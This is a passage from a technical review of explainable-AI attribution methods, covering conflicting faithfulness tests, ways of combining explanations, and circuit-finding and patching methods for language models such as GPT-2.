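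The tests' rankings of the methods also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured their consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if a test ranks the methods identically on every image and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values under 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. The method that ranks best on average may therefore be the wrong choice for the image in dispute. The study covers a single network, and the team presents it as an illustration that such tests can be unreliable.

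Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, found similar problems in tables of data. The team, from the bank Capital One, compared Deep SHAP, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, each with four baselines, on one synthetic and four public datasets. One of their tests was PGI, which adds random noise to the top k features and averages the size of the change in output over m repeats:

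PGI = (1/m) Σ |f(x) − f(x̃ⱼ)|, where x̃ⱼ is the j-th noisy copy

Another was ablation, which alters features in order of importance and tracks how the model's performance falls. They tried both tests on a logistic regression, whose true explanations are known, and shuffled a growing share of those explanations between rows. A sound test should give steadily worse scores as the share grows, which ablation did and PGI did not.

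On a dataset of spam emails, the baseline for Integrated Gradients that scored best on PGI depended on k. Examples from the opposite class scored best for k up to 11, a sample of training data from 12 to 41, and the median of each feature above 41. At the k the team had marked for comparison, a list of random numbers scored higher than Integrated Gradients with the median baseline. Changing the type of noise changed the ranking again. Across all the datasets, the tests showed little consensus about which explanations were most faithful.

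Barr and colleagues also tried scoring each explanation by how close it is to all the others, which rewards agreement. They acknowledge that if most of the candidates are poor, the best-scoring one will probably be poor too.

Neely and colleagues also have a more basic objection to using agreement as a test, which is that no attribution method has been shown to be a suitable standard for the others. On pairs of questions from the website Quora, attention rollout on DistilBERT had a Kendall's tau of 0.23 with DeepLIFT and 0.06 with Integrated Gradients, so it would score almost four times as high if DeepLIFT were the standard. They cite work that presented a higher correlation between attention and Integrated Gradients as a gain in faithfulness, though strictly it shows only that the two had become more alike.

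Their alternative is to have people judge whether an explanation fits human intuition about the case. That is a sensible check of usefulness, but it doesn't measure faithfulness, as the popularity of guided backpropagation shows.

### How a test can favour one method

Infidelity leaves the user to choose the changes I, and this choice can decide the winner. For the crop example, the squared errors are:

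| Change to the input | Gradient | Occlusion | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower fertiliser by 0.01 | Under 0.000001 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| Set one feature to zero (average over all four) | 1.02 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.031 |
| Set all four features to zero | 8.76 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

In each row, the method whose calculation most resembles the test scores best. Occlusion must score 0 in the second row because the test repeats occlusion's measurements. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values must score 0 in the third because they satisfy completeness. None of these zeros is evidence that the method is better in general.

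A deletion test can also miss an explanation method's errors if both replace removed parts of the input with the same value. If a deletion test on Schlegel and Hänsch's flood images filled patches of land with the darkest radar value, as the explanation method did, those patches would look like water in both. This would distort the test and the explanation in the same way, making the explanation look more faithful than it is.

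*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that tests with similar mechanisms tend to rank attribution methods alike. Tests that alter pixels step by step agreed with one another, as did tests that correlate attributions with the model's output. Running three deletion tests is therefore much less informative than running three different kinds of test. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) notes that LIME may have an advantage in tests that work the way it does.

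Shanklin and colleagues found a case where an explanation method and a faithfulness test match exactly. American lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons by Shapley value, with an approved applicant as the baseline. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this is the same as choosing the reasons that score highest on a particular faithfulness test. The test switches groups of factors to the approved applicant's values, weights the groups as KernelSHAP does, and correlates the fall in predicted risk with the share of the stated reasons in each group. An auditor using that test would always approve reasons chosen this way.

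They argue more generally that tests conflict because they check different claims. Infidelity checks whether the scores predict changes in the output, comprehensiveness checks whether the prediction depends on the top features, and sufficiency checks whether the top features are enough to support it. They prove that any two of these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They think users should ask which claim they need the explanation to support in their setting, instead of looking for the one correct test.

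This accounts well for conflicts like the one between deletion and insertion, but less well for the CIFAR-10 results. Replacing pixels with the average colour and replacing them with random colours both test the same claim, yet a different method came out best in each test. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that such a choice may be a matter of measurement in some settings. If so, a user who knows which claim to test still needs to try more than one replacement.

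Researchers can screen the tests themselves by measuring diagnosticity, which *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines as the probability that a test gives the more faithful of two explanations the better score. Because nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful, researchers use random scores as the less faithful one. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports that comprehensiveness and sufficiency had higher diagnosticity than other tests. This screening could rule out a test that gives random numbers high scores, as PGI did on the spam data. But a test that distinguishes SHAP from random numbers may still be unable to distinguish it from Integrated Gradients.

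### Testing explanations of language models

Many of these tests take a lot of compute on long prompts. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the mistakes of Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters on four standard benchmarks. In one benchmark of agent tasks, the inputs averaged 12,374 tokens. Removing one token at a time would take one run per token for each mistake, whereas relevance propagation needs a single backward pass.

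For each mistake, they found the first wrong token and a better alternative, then explained the difference between the model's scores for the two:

Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(better token)

An alternative token qualified only if substituting it led to a correct answer, which tests the model's output directly. About a fifth of the 926 mistakes met this and the other conditions, so the findings may not apply to mistakes that no single token can repair.

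They used AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, because earlier work had ranked it as more faithful than the alternatives, including gradient methods. That ranking depends on the tests used to produce it. In their analysis, the attributions were informative for only some mistakes. A user can check an individual case with little effort by rewriting the passage that AttnLRP ranks highest and measuring Δℓ again. If Δℓ hardly changes, the model's preference for the wrong token didn't depend on that passage's content, at least while the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

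### Which test fits which question

The tests have so many settings that a user can find a version that favours almost any method. Fixing the question, the test and the replacements before looking at the scores is safer. If two conflicting methods use different removal rules, running the test once with each rule shows whether the rule changes which method scores better. For the refused loan, querying the model directly is usually enough, because the applicant wants to know what would change the decision.

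| Question | Test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Would the output change if this feature changed? | Direct queries over the plausible range | How to divide credit among features |
| Does the explanation depend on what the network learned? | Random weights; shuffled labels | Which of the methods that pass to believe |
| Do the scores predict how far the output moves? | Infidelity, using the changes the user cares about | Other kinds of change |
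| Does the prediction depend on the top features? | Deletion or comprehensiveness, with several replacements | Redundant features; unrealistic inputs |
| Are the top features enough to support the prediction? | Insertion or sufficiency, with several replacements | Whether the prediction needs them; unrealistic inputs |
| Does a method find features that the task requires? | Removing features and retraining | Individual predictions; what the original network uses |
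| Can a method find this kind of shortcut? | A planted shortcut, confirmed by direct query | Other kinds of shortcut; whether the original network uses one |

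## Combining several explanations into one

When tests can't show which of two explanations is better, merging them is an option. Machine-learning researchers have long averaged the predictions of several models to get a more accurate prediction, and several groups have tried the same with attributions.

### Four ways to combine

The simplest way to combine explanations is to average each feature's scores, but the scores have to be on the same scale first. A gradient for income might be in probability per dollar and a SHAP value in probability, and the gradient would then be too small to affect the average much. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024) converts each explanation's scores to a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, preserving the pixels' ranking, and then averages them.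 Other researchers divide each explanation's scores by the largest one, or rescale them to run from 0 to 1.

Rescaling can change what the scores mean. Converting them to a normal distribution makes the lower half negative, even if every feature raised the prediction. Rescaling signed scores to run from 0 to 1 turns the most negative score into 0, so the feature that counts most against an applicant looks irrelevant.

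A second way is to treat each method's ranking as a ballot and apply a voting rule. The Borda count gives each feature points for its place on every ballot, which is equivalent to averaging ranks. The Kemeny–Young rule picks the ranking that reverses the fewest pairs of features, counted across all ballots. Because voting uses only ranks, it works even when the methods' scores are on different scales, but it treats a near-tie between two features the same as a wide gap.

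A third way gives some explanations more weight than others, and researchers have based the weights on different things:

- Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *AGREE*, give more weight to methods that agree with the others.
- Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés (2025), in *WISCA*, give more weight to predictions the model is sure of. For a predicted probability p, the weight is 1 − 4p(1 − p), which is 0 at p = 0.5 and 0.96 at p = 0.99.
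- Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, weight each method by its scores for complexity, stability and faithfulness.
- Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, calculate the weights that give the best score on a chosen test.

The fourth way marks down features on which the methods disagree. Decker and colleagues describe a version by Laura Rieger and Lars Kai Hansen from 2019, which divides each feature's average score by its standard deviation σ across methods:

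combined score = average / (σ + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A feature with a disputed sign has a small average and a large σ, so it ranks lower. Pirie and colleagues mention a simpler scheme by Roy and colleagues that shows the conflict instead of resolving it. It colours a feature green if LIME and SHAP give it the same sign and red if they don't.

### Why averaging can help

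Suppose a feature has a true attribution t, and several methods estimate it as φ₁, φ₂ and so on, with an average of φ̄. Each method's error has two parts:

φᵢ − t = (φᵢ − φ̄) + (φ̄ − t)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the methods leaves only the two squared parts, because deviations from an average sum to zero. Rearranged, the result is

(φ̄ − t)² = average of (φᵢ − t)² − average of (φᵢ − φ̄)²

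The squared error of the average therefore equals the methods' mean squared error minus their spread. Krogh and Vedelsby published this result for groups of neural networks in 1994, and Decker and colleagues extended it to weighted averages of explanations. Three pairs of errors show what it does and doesn't promise:

| Errors of the two methods | Mean squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average | Squared error of the better method |
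|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and −0.2 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0 and 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |

In the first row, the errors partly cancel, so the average is more accurate than either method. In the second, both methods have the same error, so averaging doesn't reduce it. In the third, one method is exactly right, and averaging it with the other introduces error. With two methods, the average is more accurate than the better one only if their errors have opposite signs and the larger error is less than three times the size of the smaller.

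The formula guarantees only that the average has an expected squared error no higher than that of a method picked at random. This is still useful to someone who doesn't know which method is best.

Averaging works best on random sampling error, because independent errors tend to cancel. If one run of SHAP has a standard error of 0.1, the average of 25 independent runs has a standard error of 0.02. Errors with a shared cause don't cancel, so if LIME and occlusion both fill a patch of land with a value that looks like water, their average will contain the same mistake.

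Users can calculate the spread but not the errors. The mean squared error can't be smaller than the spread, so if several methods do estimate the same quantity and their results are far apart, at least one of them must be badly wrong.

### Averages against the best single method

The experiments with plain averages mostly fit the formula. Tětková and colleagues trained networks to spot fungal infection and missing husk in photographs of barley grains, and explained the networks' predictions with 13 methods. On many of their quality measures, the average map did better than a randomly chosen method. They call the average a "relatively 'safe'" choice for people who have no time to evaluate the methods.

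Beating the best method is harder. Decker and colleagues combined seven methods on 500 photographs and scored the results by infidelity, where lower is better:

| Network | Best single method | Plain average | Optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 (SmoothGrad) | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 (SmoothGrad) | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 (Grad-CAM) | 0.479 | 0.443 |
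| DeiT | 0.385 (Grad-CAM) | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| SwinT | 0.367 (SmoothGrad) | 0.377 | 0.335 |

The plain average did worse than the best single method on all five networks, though sometimes only slightly. The optimised weights did better on all five. The program chooses these weights separately for each image, and they are never negative and add up to 1. One method can receive all the weight, so the best possible weights can't do worse than the best single method on the test used to set them. In practice, the program estimates the weights from 50 random alterations of each image. The scores in the table come from 200 new alterations, so the gain is not just from fitting the first 50.

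It is less clear that blending produced the gain. The weights varied from almost 0 to almost 1 between images, so the program sometimes came close to picking a single method. The table compares the program with the single method that did best on average. A fairer comparison would use the best single method for each image, but Decker and colleagues don't report it.

A gain on one faithfulness test may also not carry over to another. In a test that removed the top-ranked pixels from images given to ResNet18, the weights optimised to reduce infidelity did slightly worse than the plain average, and worse than guided backpropagation alone. The best results came from the weights optimised for robustness, which means that small changes to the input change the explanation little.

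Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, state that a combined explanation can't be more robust than its most robust member. The results of Decker and colleagues show that this doesn't hold for every measure of robustness. On CIFAR-10, the plain average was less sensitive to small changes in the input (0.553) than the most robust of its six members (0.617). Averaging can cancel random instability, as it does other random errors.

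Optimising for robustness alone is risky, though, because an explanation that ignored the model and the input would be perfectly robust. Guided backpropagation was the most robust single method on three of the four networks where Decker and colleagues tried it, yet its maps barely change when the network's weights are randomised. Their default version therefore optimises for infidelity and robustness together. It takes between 8 and 39 seconds per image on a graphics processor, mostly because it recomputes every explanation for the altered images.

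### Votes and their assumptions

Voting rules come with their own theory. Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, explain that the rules are reliable if each ranking π is an independent, noisy copy of one true ranking π*, with probability

P(π | π*) ∝ exp(−γ d(π, π*))

Here d is the distance between the two rankings and γ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. Hwang and colleagues use a similar model as their benchmark for repeated runs of SHAP, where it is a natural assumption. It is a much stronger assumption when the rankings come from ten different methods.

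Xu and colleagues used ten methods to rank patches of each image, masked the top 20 patches and measured the classifier's remaining accuracy, where lower is better. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best single method scored 0.34 and the plain average 0.37. Four voting rules applied to all ten methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, so none beat the best single method. The team then kept only the top few explanations, using the smallest number whose distances fitted the formula. With this shortlist, the same rules scored 0.30 to 0.32.

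They conclude that voting works when the explanations fit the noise model. The evidence is incomplete, because the shortlist also removes weak explanations and the published comparison gives the plain average only for the full set. Since nobody knows the true ranking, they measured each explanation's distance from the combined one. A good fit therefore shows only that the explanations cluster around a consensus, which could still be wrong. On a second measure, based on how the model's predictions changed, the best single method still did better than every voting rule (0.34 against 0.37 to 0.43, where lower is better).

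Pirie and colleagues combined feature rankings from several methods, giving more weight to rankings that agreed with the others. One version measured agreement by counting the top features that methods shared. Another took the five cases with the most similar explanations under one method and checked whether their explanations were also similar under a second. The researchers tested the combined rankings by using them as feature weights in a simple predictor that bases each prediction on the outcomes of the most similar cases. Weighting by agreement was no better than averaging the ranks for explanations of whole datasets, but for explanations of single predictions it matched or beat averaging on seven of eight datasets.

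That result is modest because ties count as successes. The test also rewards features that predict the outcome, even if the original network doesn't use them. A more basic problem is that closely related methods can outweigh a better one. If a user combines three versions of SHAP with occlusion, the three will tend to agree, and occlusion will get the least weight even when it is right.

### Weights based on certainty or quality

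Banegas-Luna and colleagues tested their weights on six synthetic datasets with 10 to 75 features, of which a known formula used three or four. The weighted combination ranked all the features in the formula first in four of the six datasets. Simple voting and the ordinary average often came close. The geometric mean failed badly because a single score of zero makes a feature's combined score zero, however high its other scores are.

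The combined results were mostly similar to those of the best single methods, so the advantage was not having to know beforehand which methods were best. But the explanations pool all the predictions in a dataset. For a single refused loan, the certainty weight multiplies the SHAP and LIME scores by the same number, so it can't help decide between them.

A strange combined explanation isn't necessarily wrong. In a test on real cervical cancer data, the patient's identification number ranked among the most important features for three of the six models. A sensible model would ignore that number, but these three may really have relied on it.

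Chatterjee and colleagues combined LIME, SHAP and Anchor. Anchor explains predictions with rules, which they converted into scores. They aimed only to avoid the worst result on stability, faithfulness or complexity. SHAP on its own was the most stable on all five datasets, and on one credit dataset the combined explanation had the worst or joint-worst faithfulness. The combined explanation did best on complexity, but the complexity score depends only on the features' ranks, so any two rankings of the same features score the same unless there are ties. This result may therefore reflect little more than how each method handles ties. The main comparison also used only five or ten predictions per dataset.

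### When the methods measure different things

The error formula assumes that all the methods estimate one true attribution, but gradient times input and occlusion estimate different quantities. In the crop example they give fertiliser −1.12 and 0.84, which average to −0.14. This average describes neither the slope at the current dose nor what would happen without fertiliser. It makes fertiliser look as if it hardly mattered, although both methods rank it first.

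The other ways of combining these two explanations don't solve the problem:

| Way of combining | a (fertiliser) | b (sunlight) | c (rain) | d (irrigation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.14 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average of absolute scores, each list scaled to a maximum of 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Average rank by absolute size | 1 | 2 | 3.25 | 3.75 |
| Average divided by σ + ε, with ε = 0.01 | −0.14 | 60 | 0.96 | 0 |

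The second row uses the same rescaling as Decker and colleagues. Dropping the signs makes the two methods appear to agree perfectly on fertiliser, and the average rank hides the conflict in the same way. Dividing by the spread puts sunlight far ahead of everything else only because both methods happen to give it exactly 0.6.

Optimised weights would depend almost entirely on the test used to optimise them. If the test sets one feature at a time to zero, occlusion gets all the weight. If it lowers fertiliser slightly, gradient times input gets about 99%. The test would in effect determine whether the combined explanation describes removing a feature or changing it slightly, and the user might never notice.

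Averaging explanations works when they are noisy estimates of the same quantity. If they estimate different quantities, averaging makes sense only when the average has a clear meaning of its own, as a Shapley value does. Averaging Integrated Gradients over many baselines also makes sense, because the result compares an applicant with a range of people instead of just one. A useful check is whether someone can say in one sentence what the combined number measures.

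Combining methods also doesn't remove the limits that apply to each one. An average of SHAP and Integrated Gradients with fixed weights and a shared baseline is still complete and linear, so the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to it.

### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Another approach is to change the model instead of the explanations. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues reward agreement during training, which minimises

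L = (1 − λ) × prediction error − λ × [μs + (1 − μ)p]

Here, s is the Spearman correlation and p the Pearson correlation between two explanations of the same training example, one from the gradient and one from Integrated Gradients. λ sets how much agreement counts relative to accuracy, and μ balances the two correlations. The published formula has a plus sign before λ, which would penalise agreement and is presumably a misprint. Gradient-based training can't use ranks directly because they change in jumps, so the team used a smooth approximation.

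They treat Integrated Gradients as the average slope along the path from the baseline to the input. They reason that if the slope at the input has to match that average, the easiest solution for the network is to keep the slope nearly constant along the path.

They trained small networks on three tables with six or seven features. On data about house prices in California, the gradient and Integrated Gradients put 87% of feature pairs in the same order after ordinary training and 96% after training with λ = 0.5. SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, to 79%, although neither was part of the training. The cost in accuracy varied:

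| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary network | Network trained for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% |
| California housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% |

The linear model is the relevant comparison because it barely needs attribution methods. On the housing data, training the network for agreement halved its advantage over the linear model. A version that rewarded only the Pearson correlation fell to 80.3%, below the linear model.

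Agreement can rise without the explanations becoming more faithful, because the network might learn a function for which all the methods give similar but uninformative scores. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this by adding one random feature for every real one and counting how often a random feature reached the top five. For LIME on the electricity data, this happened in 11.8% of explanations after ordinary training and 9.1% after training for agreement. With random scores, it would happen more than 98% of the time. Most of the other results also improved or changed little, but for SHAP on the housing data the figure rose from 8.7% to 20.4%.

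This answers the crudest form of the objection, because the explanations didn't become noise, at least on these datasets. But the test checks only whether a method can separate useful features from useless ones. It doesn't check whether the order and signs of the useful features are right, which is what people usually disagree about.

The training also appears to make the network itself simpler. As λ rose, a linear fit to the network's output became more accurate, which supports the team's reasoning. If the slopes do vary less, that is a good reason for the gradient and the average slope to agree. However, penalising large weights improved the linear fit by a similar amount and hardly changed agreement, so the team concludes that making a model more linear isn't enough to make the explanations agree. This comparison isn't decisive, because the team measured the fit by its absolute error,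 which can fall just because smaller weights shrink the outputs.

After this kind of training, agreement is much weaker evidence that an explanation is right, because the developer has trained the model to produce it. Vascotto and colleagues cite earlier work that found that, for any classifier, someone can construct another that behaves the same on the available data but has misleading explanations. A lender could therefore produce explanations that agree but are of little use to an auditor. The new explanations also describe a new model, so an applicant can't use them to learn why the old one refused a loan.

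### When combining is justified

The strongest case for combining is repeated runs of one sampling method, where only the random seed differs. Combining different methods is reasonable under stricter conditions:

- They estimate the same quantity, with the same output, features, baseline and removal rule.
- Their errors have different causes. Two versions of the same calculation add little.
- None of them is known to be much worse than the rest. If TreeSHAP gives the exact values the user wants, averaging it with KernelSHAP can only add error.
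- The combination beats its best member on a test that the user chose beforehand and didn't use to set the weights.

Users can check the first condition without running anything, and most conflicts between gradient methods and removal methods don't meet it. When interactions cause the conflict, splitting the data into regions where the methods agree can help, but the scores then describe effects within a region. When the conditions hold, the spread of each feature's scores belongs next to the combined score, since an average of 0.3 could come from scores of 0.29 and 0.31 or from −0.4 and 1.0.

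## Conflicts between methods that look inside language models

Attribution methods can score the parts of a network as well as the parts of its input. Researchers use them to find which components of a language model produce a behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. These scores can conflict for some of the same reasons as input scores, including the choice of baseline and removal rule. Removing a component also changes the inputs of every later component, and some of these may then compensate for the loss. Input scores don't have this complication, because removing one pixel leaves the others unchanged.

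### Components and methods

A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and updates it layer by layer. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. The heads and the MLP read from the residual stream and add their outputs to it. GPT-2 small, a common test model, has 144 heads and 12 MLPs across its 12 layers.

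One standard task is indirect object identification (IOI). After "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should score "Mary" higher than "John" as the next word. Researchers pair this clean prompt with a corrupted one, for example by changing the second "John" to "Mary", and measure the difference between the two names' scores on each prompt.

Ablation applies occlusion to a model's internal components. It replaces a component's output with zeros, with its average over many prompts, or with its output on another prompt, which researchers call resampling. Activation patching copies a component's output between a clean run and a corrupted run. Noising puts the corrupted output into the clean run, and denoising puts the clean output into the corrupted run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes noising as a test of whether a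 component is necessary and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient.

Patching takes a separate run for every component or connection, and GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. If a is a component's activation, a + δ is the value that replaces it and M is the output measure, the true effect is M(a + δ) − M(a), and the estimate is

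Δ̂ = ∇ₐM · δ

Attribution patching is gradient times input with the other run as the baseline. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to connections, and EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two runs, much as Integrated Gradients does.

Researchers use such scores to find a circuit. They can keep the highest-scoring connections or, as the ACDC method does, remove connections one by one as long as the output hardly changes. They then test the circuit's faithfulness by replacing everything outside it and comparing the output with the full model's.

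Probes and sparse autoencoders look for information in the activations. A probe is a classifier that reads something, such as the tense of a sentence, from an activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + Dz

The columns of D are the directions, b is a constant, and z is a list of numbers that are mostly zero. Each entry of z is an SAE feature, which ideally corresponds to a single concept.

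### When either of two heads is enough

Noising and denoising can give opposite results even when both are exact. Suppose two networks each have two heads, which output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. In the first network, either head is enough for a score of 1, so the score is M = min(1, h₁ + h₂). In the second, both heads are needed, so M = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1). Both networks score 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

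If either head alone is enough, noising the first changes nothing because the second still outputs 1, while denoising the first in the corrupted run restores the full score. If both heads are needed, noising one destroys the score, and denoising only one has no effect.

| Measure of one head's effect | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Noising | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising | 1 | 0 |
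| Average of noising and denoising | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, from corrupted to clean | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who used only noising would conclude that neither head matters in the first network, and someone who used only denoising would conclude the same about the second. The results in the last three rows don't lead to that mistake, but they are the same for both networks. Only the conflict between noising and denoising shows whether the heads can replace each other or depend on each other.

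Noising both heads together would also reveal the redundancy. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, so testing every pair is feasible, but larger groups soon become too numerous to test them all.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a real case of redundancy in GPT-2 small. Three connections form a path from the input to the first MLP, then to a late attention head, then to the output. On the IOI task, cutting any one of them left the model's accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. A researcher who ablated one connection at a time would conclude that none of the three matters. This case is more complicated than the two-head example because cutting any one connection already breaks the path, so the remaining two must also matter through other routes.

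Backup heads are another form of redundancy. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work on IOI by Wang and colleagues, who found heads that do little in a normal run but take over when the main heads are ablated. Ablating a main head therefore understates its normal contribution, because the measured effect includes the backup heads' response. A backup head would look irrelevant if only it were ablated.

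### Zero or average

A hobbyist described on an online forum how the choice of replacement value for an attention head's output had nearly led to a false finding. The experiment examined a feature from an SAE trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The feature responded when a word or phrase appeared for the second time. On 2,000 prompts that repeated a pattern, replacing one head's output with zero cut the feature's activation by 57%, so it looked as if that head alone drove the feature. Replacing the output with its average over the same prompts raised the activation by 7%. With average values, no head in the layer changed the activation by more than about 14%.

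The usual explanation is that the head's output was never exactly zero during training, so setting it to zero affects the network unpredictably. Replacing the output with its average also has a problem here, because every prompt used to calculate the average contained a repetition. If the head outputs 5 on all of them, zeroing removes the whole signal, but the average is also 5, so substituting it changes nothing. Zeroing would then measure everything the head contributes, while substituting the average would measure only how that contribution varies between prompts. To test whether the head signals repetition, the average should come from prompts without repetition.

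The 57% figure may therefore be less of an illusion than it seems, but this experiment can't settle the matter because it covers only one layer of one model. The two replacements also agreed on another SAE feature, which fell by about 30% under both when a different head was ablated.

### Errors in attribution patching

Attribution patching can also conflict with activation patching, even when both use the same prompts and the same replacement. Here one method is an approximation of the other, so any difference is an error. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write this error as

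M(a + δ) − M(a) − ∇ₐM · δ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. For a simple example, take M = a², a = 1 and δ = 1. The true effect is 3 and the gradient estimate is 2. The second-order term is 1, so adding it corrects the estimate exactly.

Most of the curvature in the network's response to a patch comes from later layers rather than from the patched component itself. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation (0.04) between the component's local curvature and the curvature of the whole network's response, which was 2 to 66 times as large. Correcting the estimates with local curvature alone produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

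They propose calculating the second-order term for the whole network, either once or in several smaller steps along the way from a to a + δ. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
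| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The correction works well in the first two rows. In the third, the patch changes the activation so much that a single correction overshoots. In the last row, even five steps barely help, and the same is broadly true of factual recall in the other models. Averaging the gradient over ten points, as Integrated Gradients does, left an error of 63.9%. Completeness implies that this average must equal the true effect when it uses enough points. Either the output changes too abruptly for ten points to capture, or something other than curvature causes most of the error on these tasks.

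These errors can change which components a researcher reports. Earlier work on IOI found that one head in GPT-2 detects repeated names. Activation patching ranked this head 7th, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also offer a warning score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the original estimate. This head scored 1.32, above their threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off. The score is therefore useful for deciding which components to check with activation patching, but a high score alone is a poor reason to reject an estimate.

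### Circuits that change with the data and settings

To find a circuit, researchers also average the scores over many prompts and choose a cut-off. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied how much the result varies. They first measured the effects of connections in GPT-2 small exactly, without gradient approximation. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half its average effect. With EAP, it was often larger than the average. The effects therefore vary between prompts even when measured exactly, and the approximation adds noise.

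They then drew 100 new sets of prompts at random from the original set, found a circuit for each and compared the circuits by Jaccard index. The average across three models and three tasks was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher average of 0.799. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8 across at least 100 such resamples.

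Changing the method's settings had larger effects. Seven configurations of EAP and its variants were used to find circuits in a one-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.2, for a task in which the model must complete a range such as "from 1732 to 17" with a later year. Two were versions of EAP-IG that differed in how they combined scores across prompts and in what they used as replacement values. Their circuits overlapped little, with a Jaccard index of 0.086, but matched the full model about equally well, giving a different answer from it on 20% and 19% of prompts.

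The index somewhat exaggerates the conflict because the circuits differ in size, with 10 and 28 connections. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, the index would be only 0.36. The conflict is still substantial, because the circuits shared only three connections.

The lowest index on IOI was 0.071, but this is weak evidence that a model has several mechanisms, because every IOI circuit in the comparison gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Circuits that fail to reproduce the behaviour can differ simply because they are wrong in different ways. Méloux and colleagues measured instability, which better estimation might reduce. They distinguish it from non-identifiability, where several circuits would fit equally well even with unlimited data.

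### Accurate circuits with little overlap

Chen and colleagues looked for the second situation directly. After finding one circuit for a task in GPT-2, they searched for another and penalised it for reusing the first one's connections. They tested each circuit by setting all other connections to zero. On IOI, they found two circuits that chose the right name every time:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
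|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. That is about twice the roughly 46 that two random sets of these sizes would share, though Chen and colleagues call it close to chance. They found similar pairs for eight other tasks, with overlaps of 5% to 11%.

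They conclude that a model can have several different mechanisms for one task, all of them active in normal use. The last row of the table doesn't fit this conclusion well. Removing circuit A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections in place, yet the remaining network does no better than guessing. If B were a complete second mechanism working alongside A, the model should still have been able to do the task. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the other connections interfere with B when A is missing.

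Their further results suggest that the shared part matters a great deal. Across 20 circuits for IOI, only 11 connections appeared in all of them, but random sets of the same size would have none in common. When the team kept only shared connections, accuracy stayed above 90% with as few as 11. The three connections that form the path described earlier achieved 86.7% on their own. When the search could not use any of those three, it found no circuit for the whole IOI task with accuracy above 80%, but it did find good circuits when the team separated the prompts by the order of the names.

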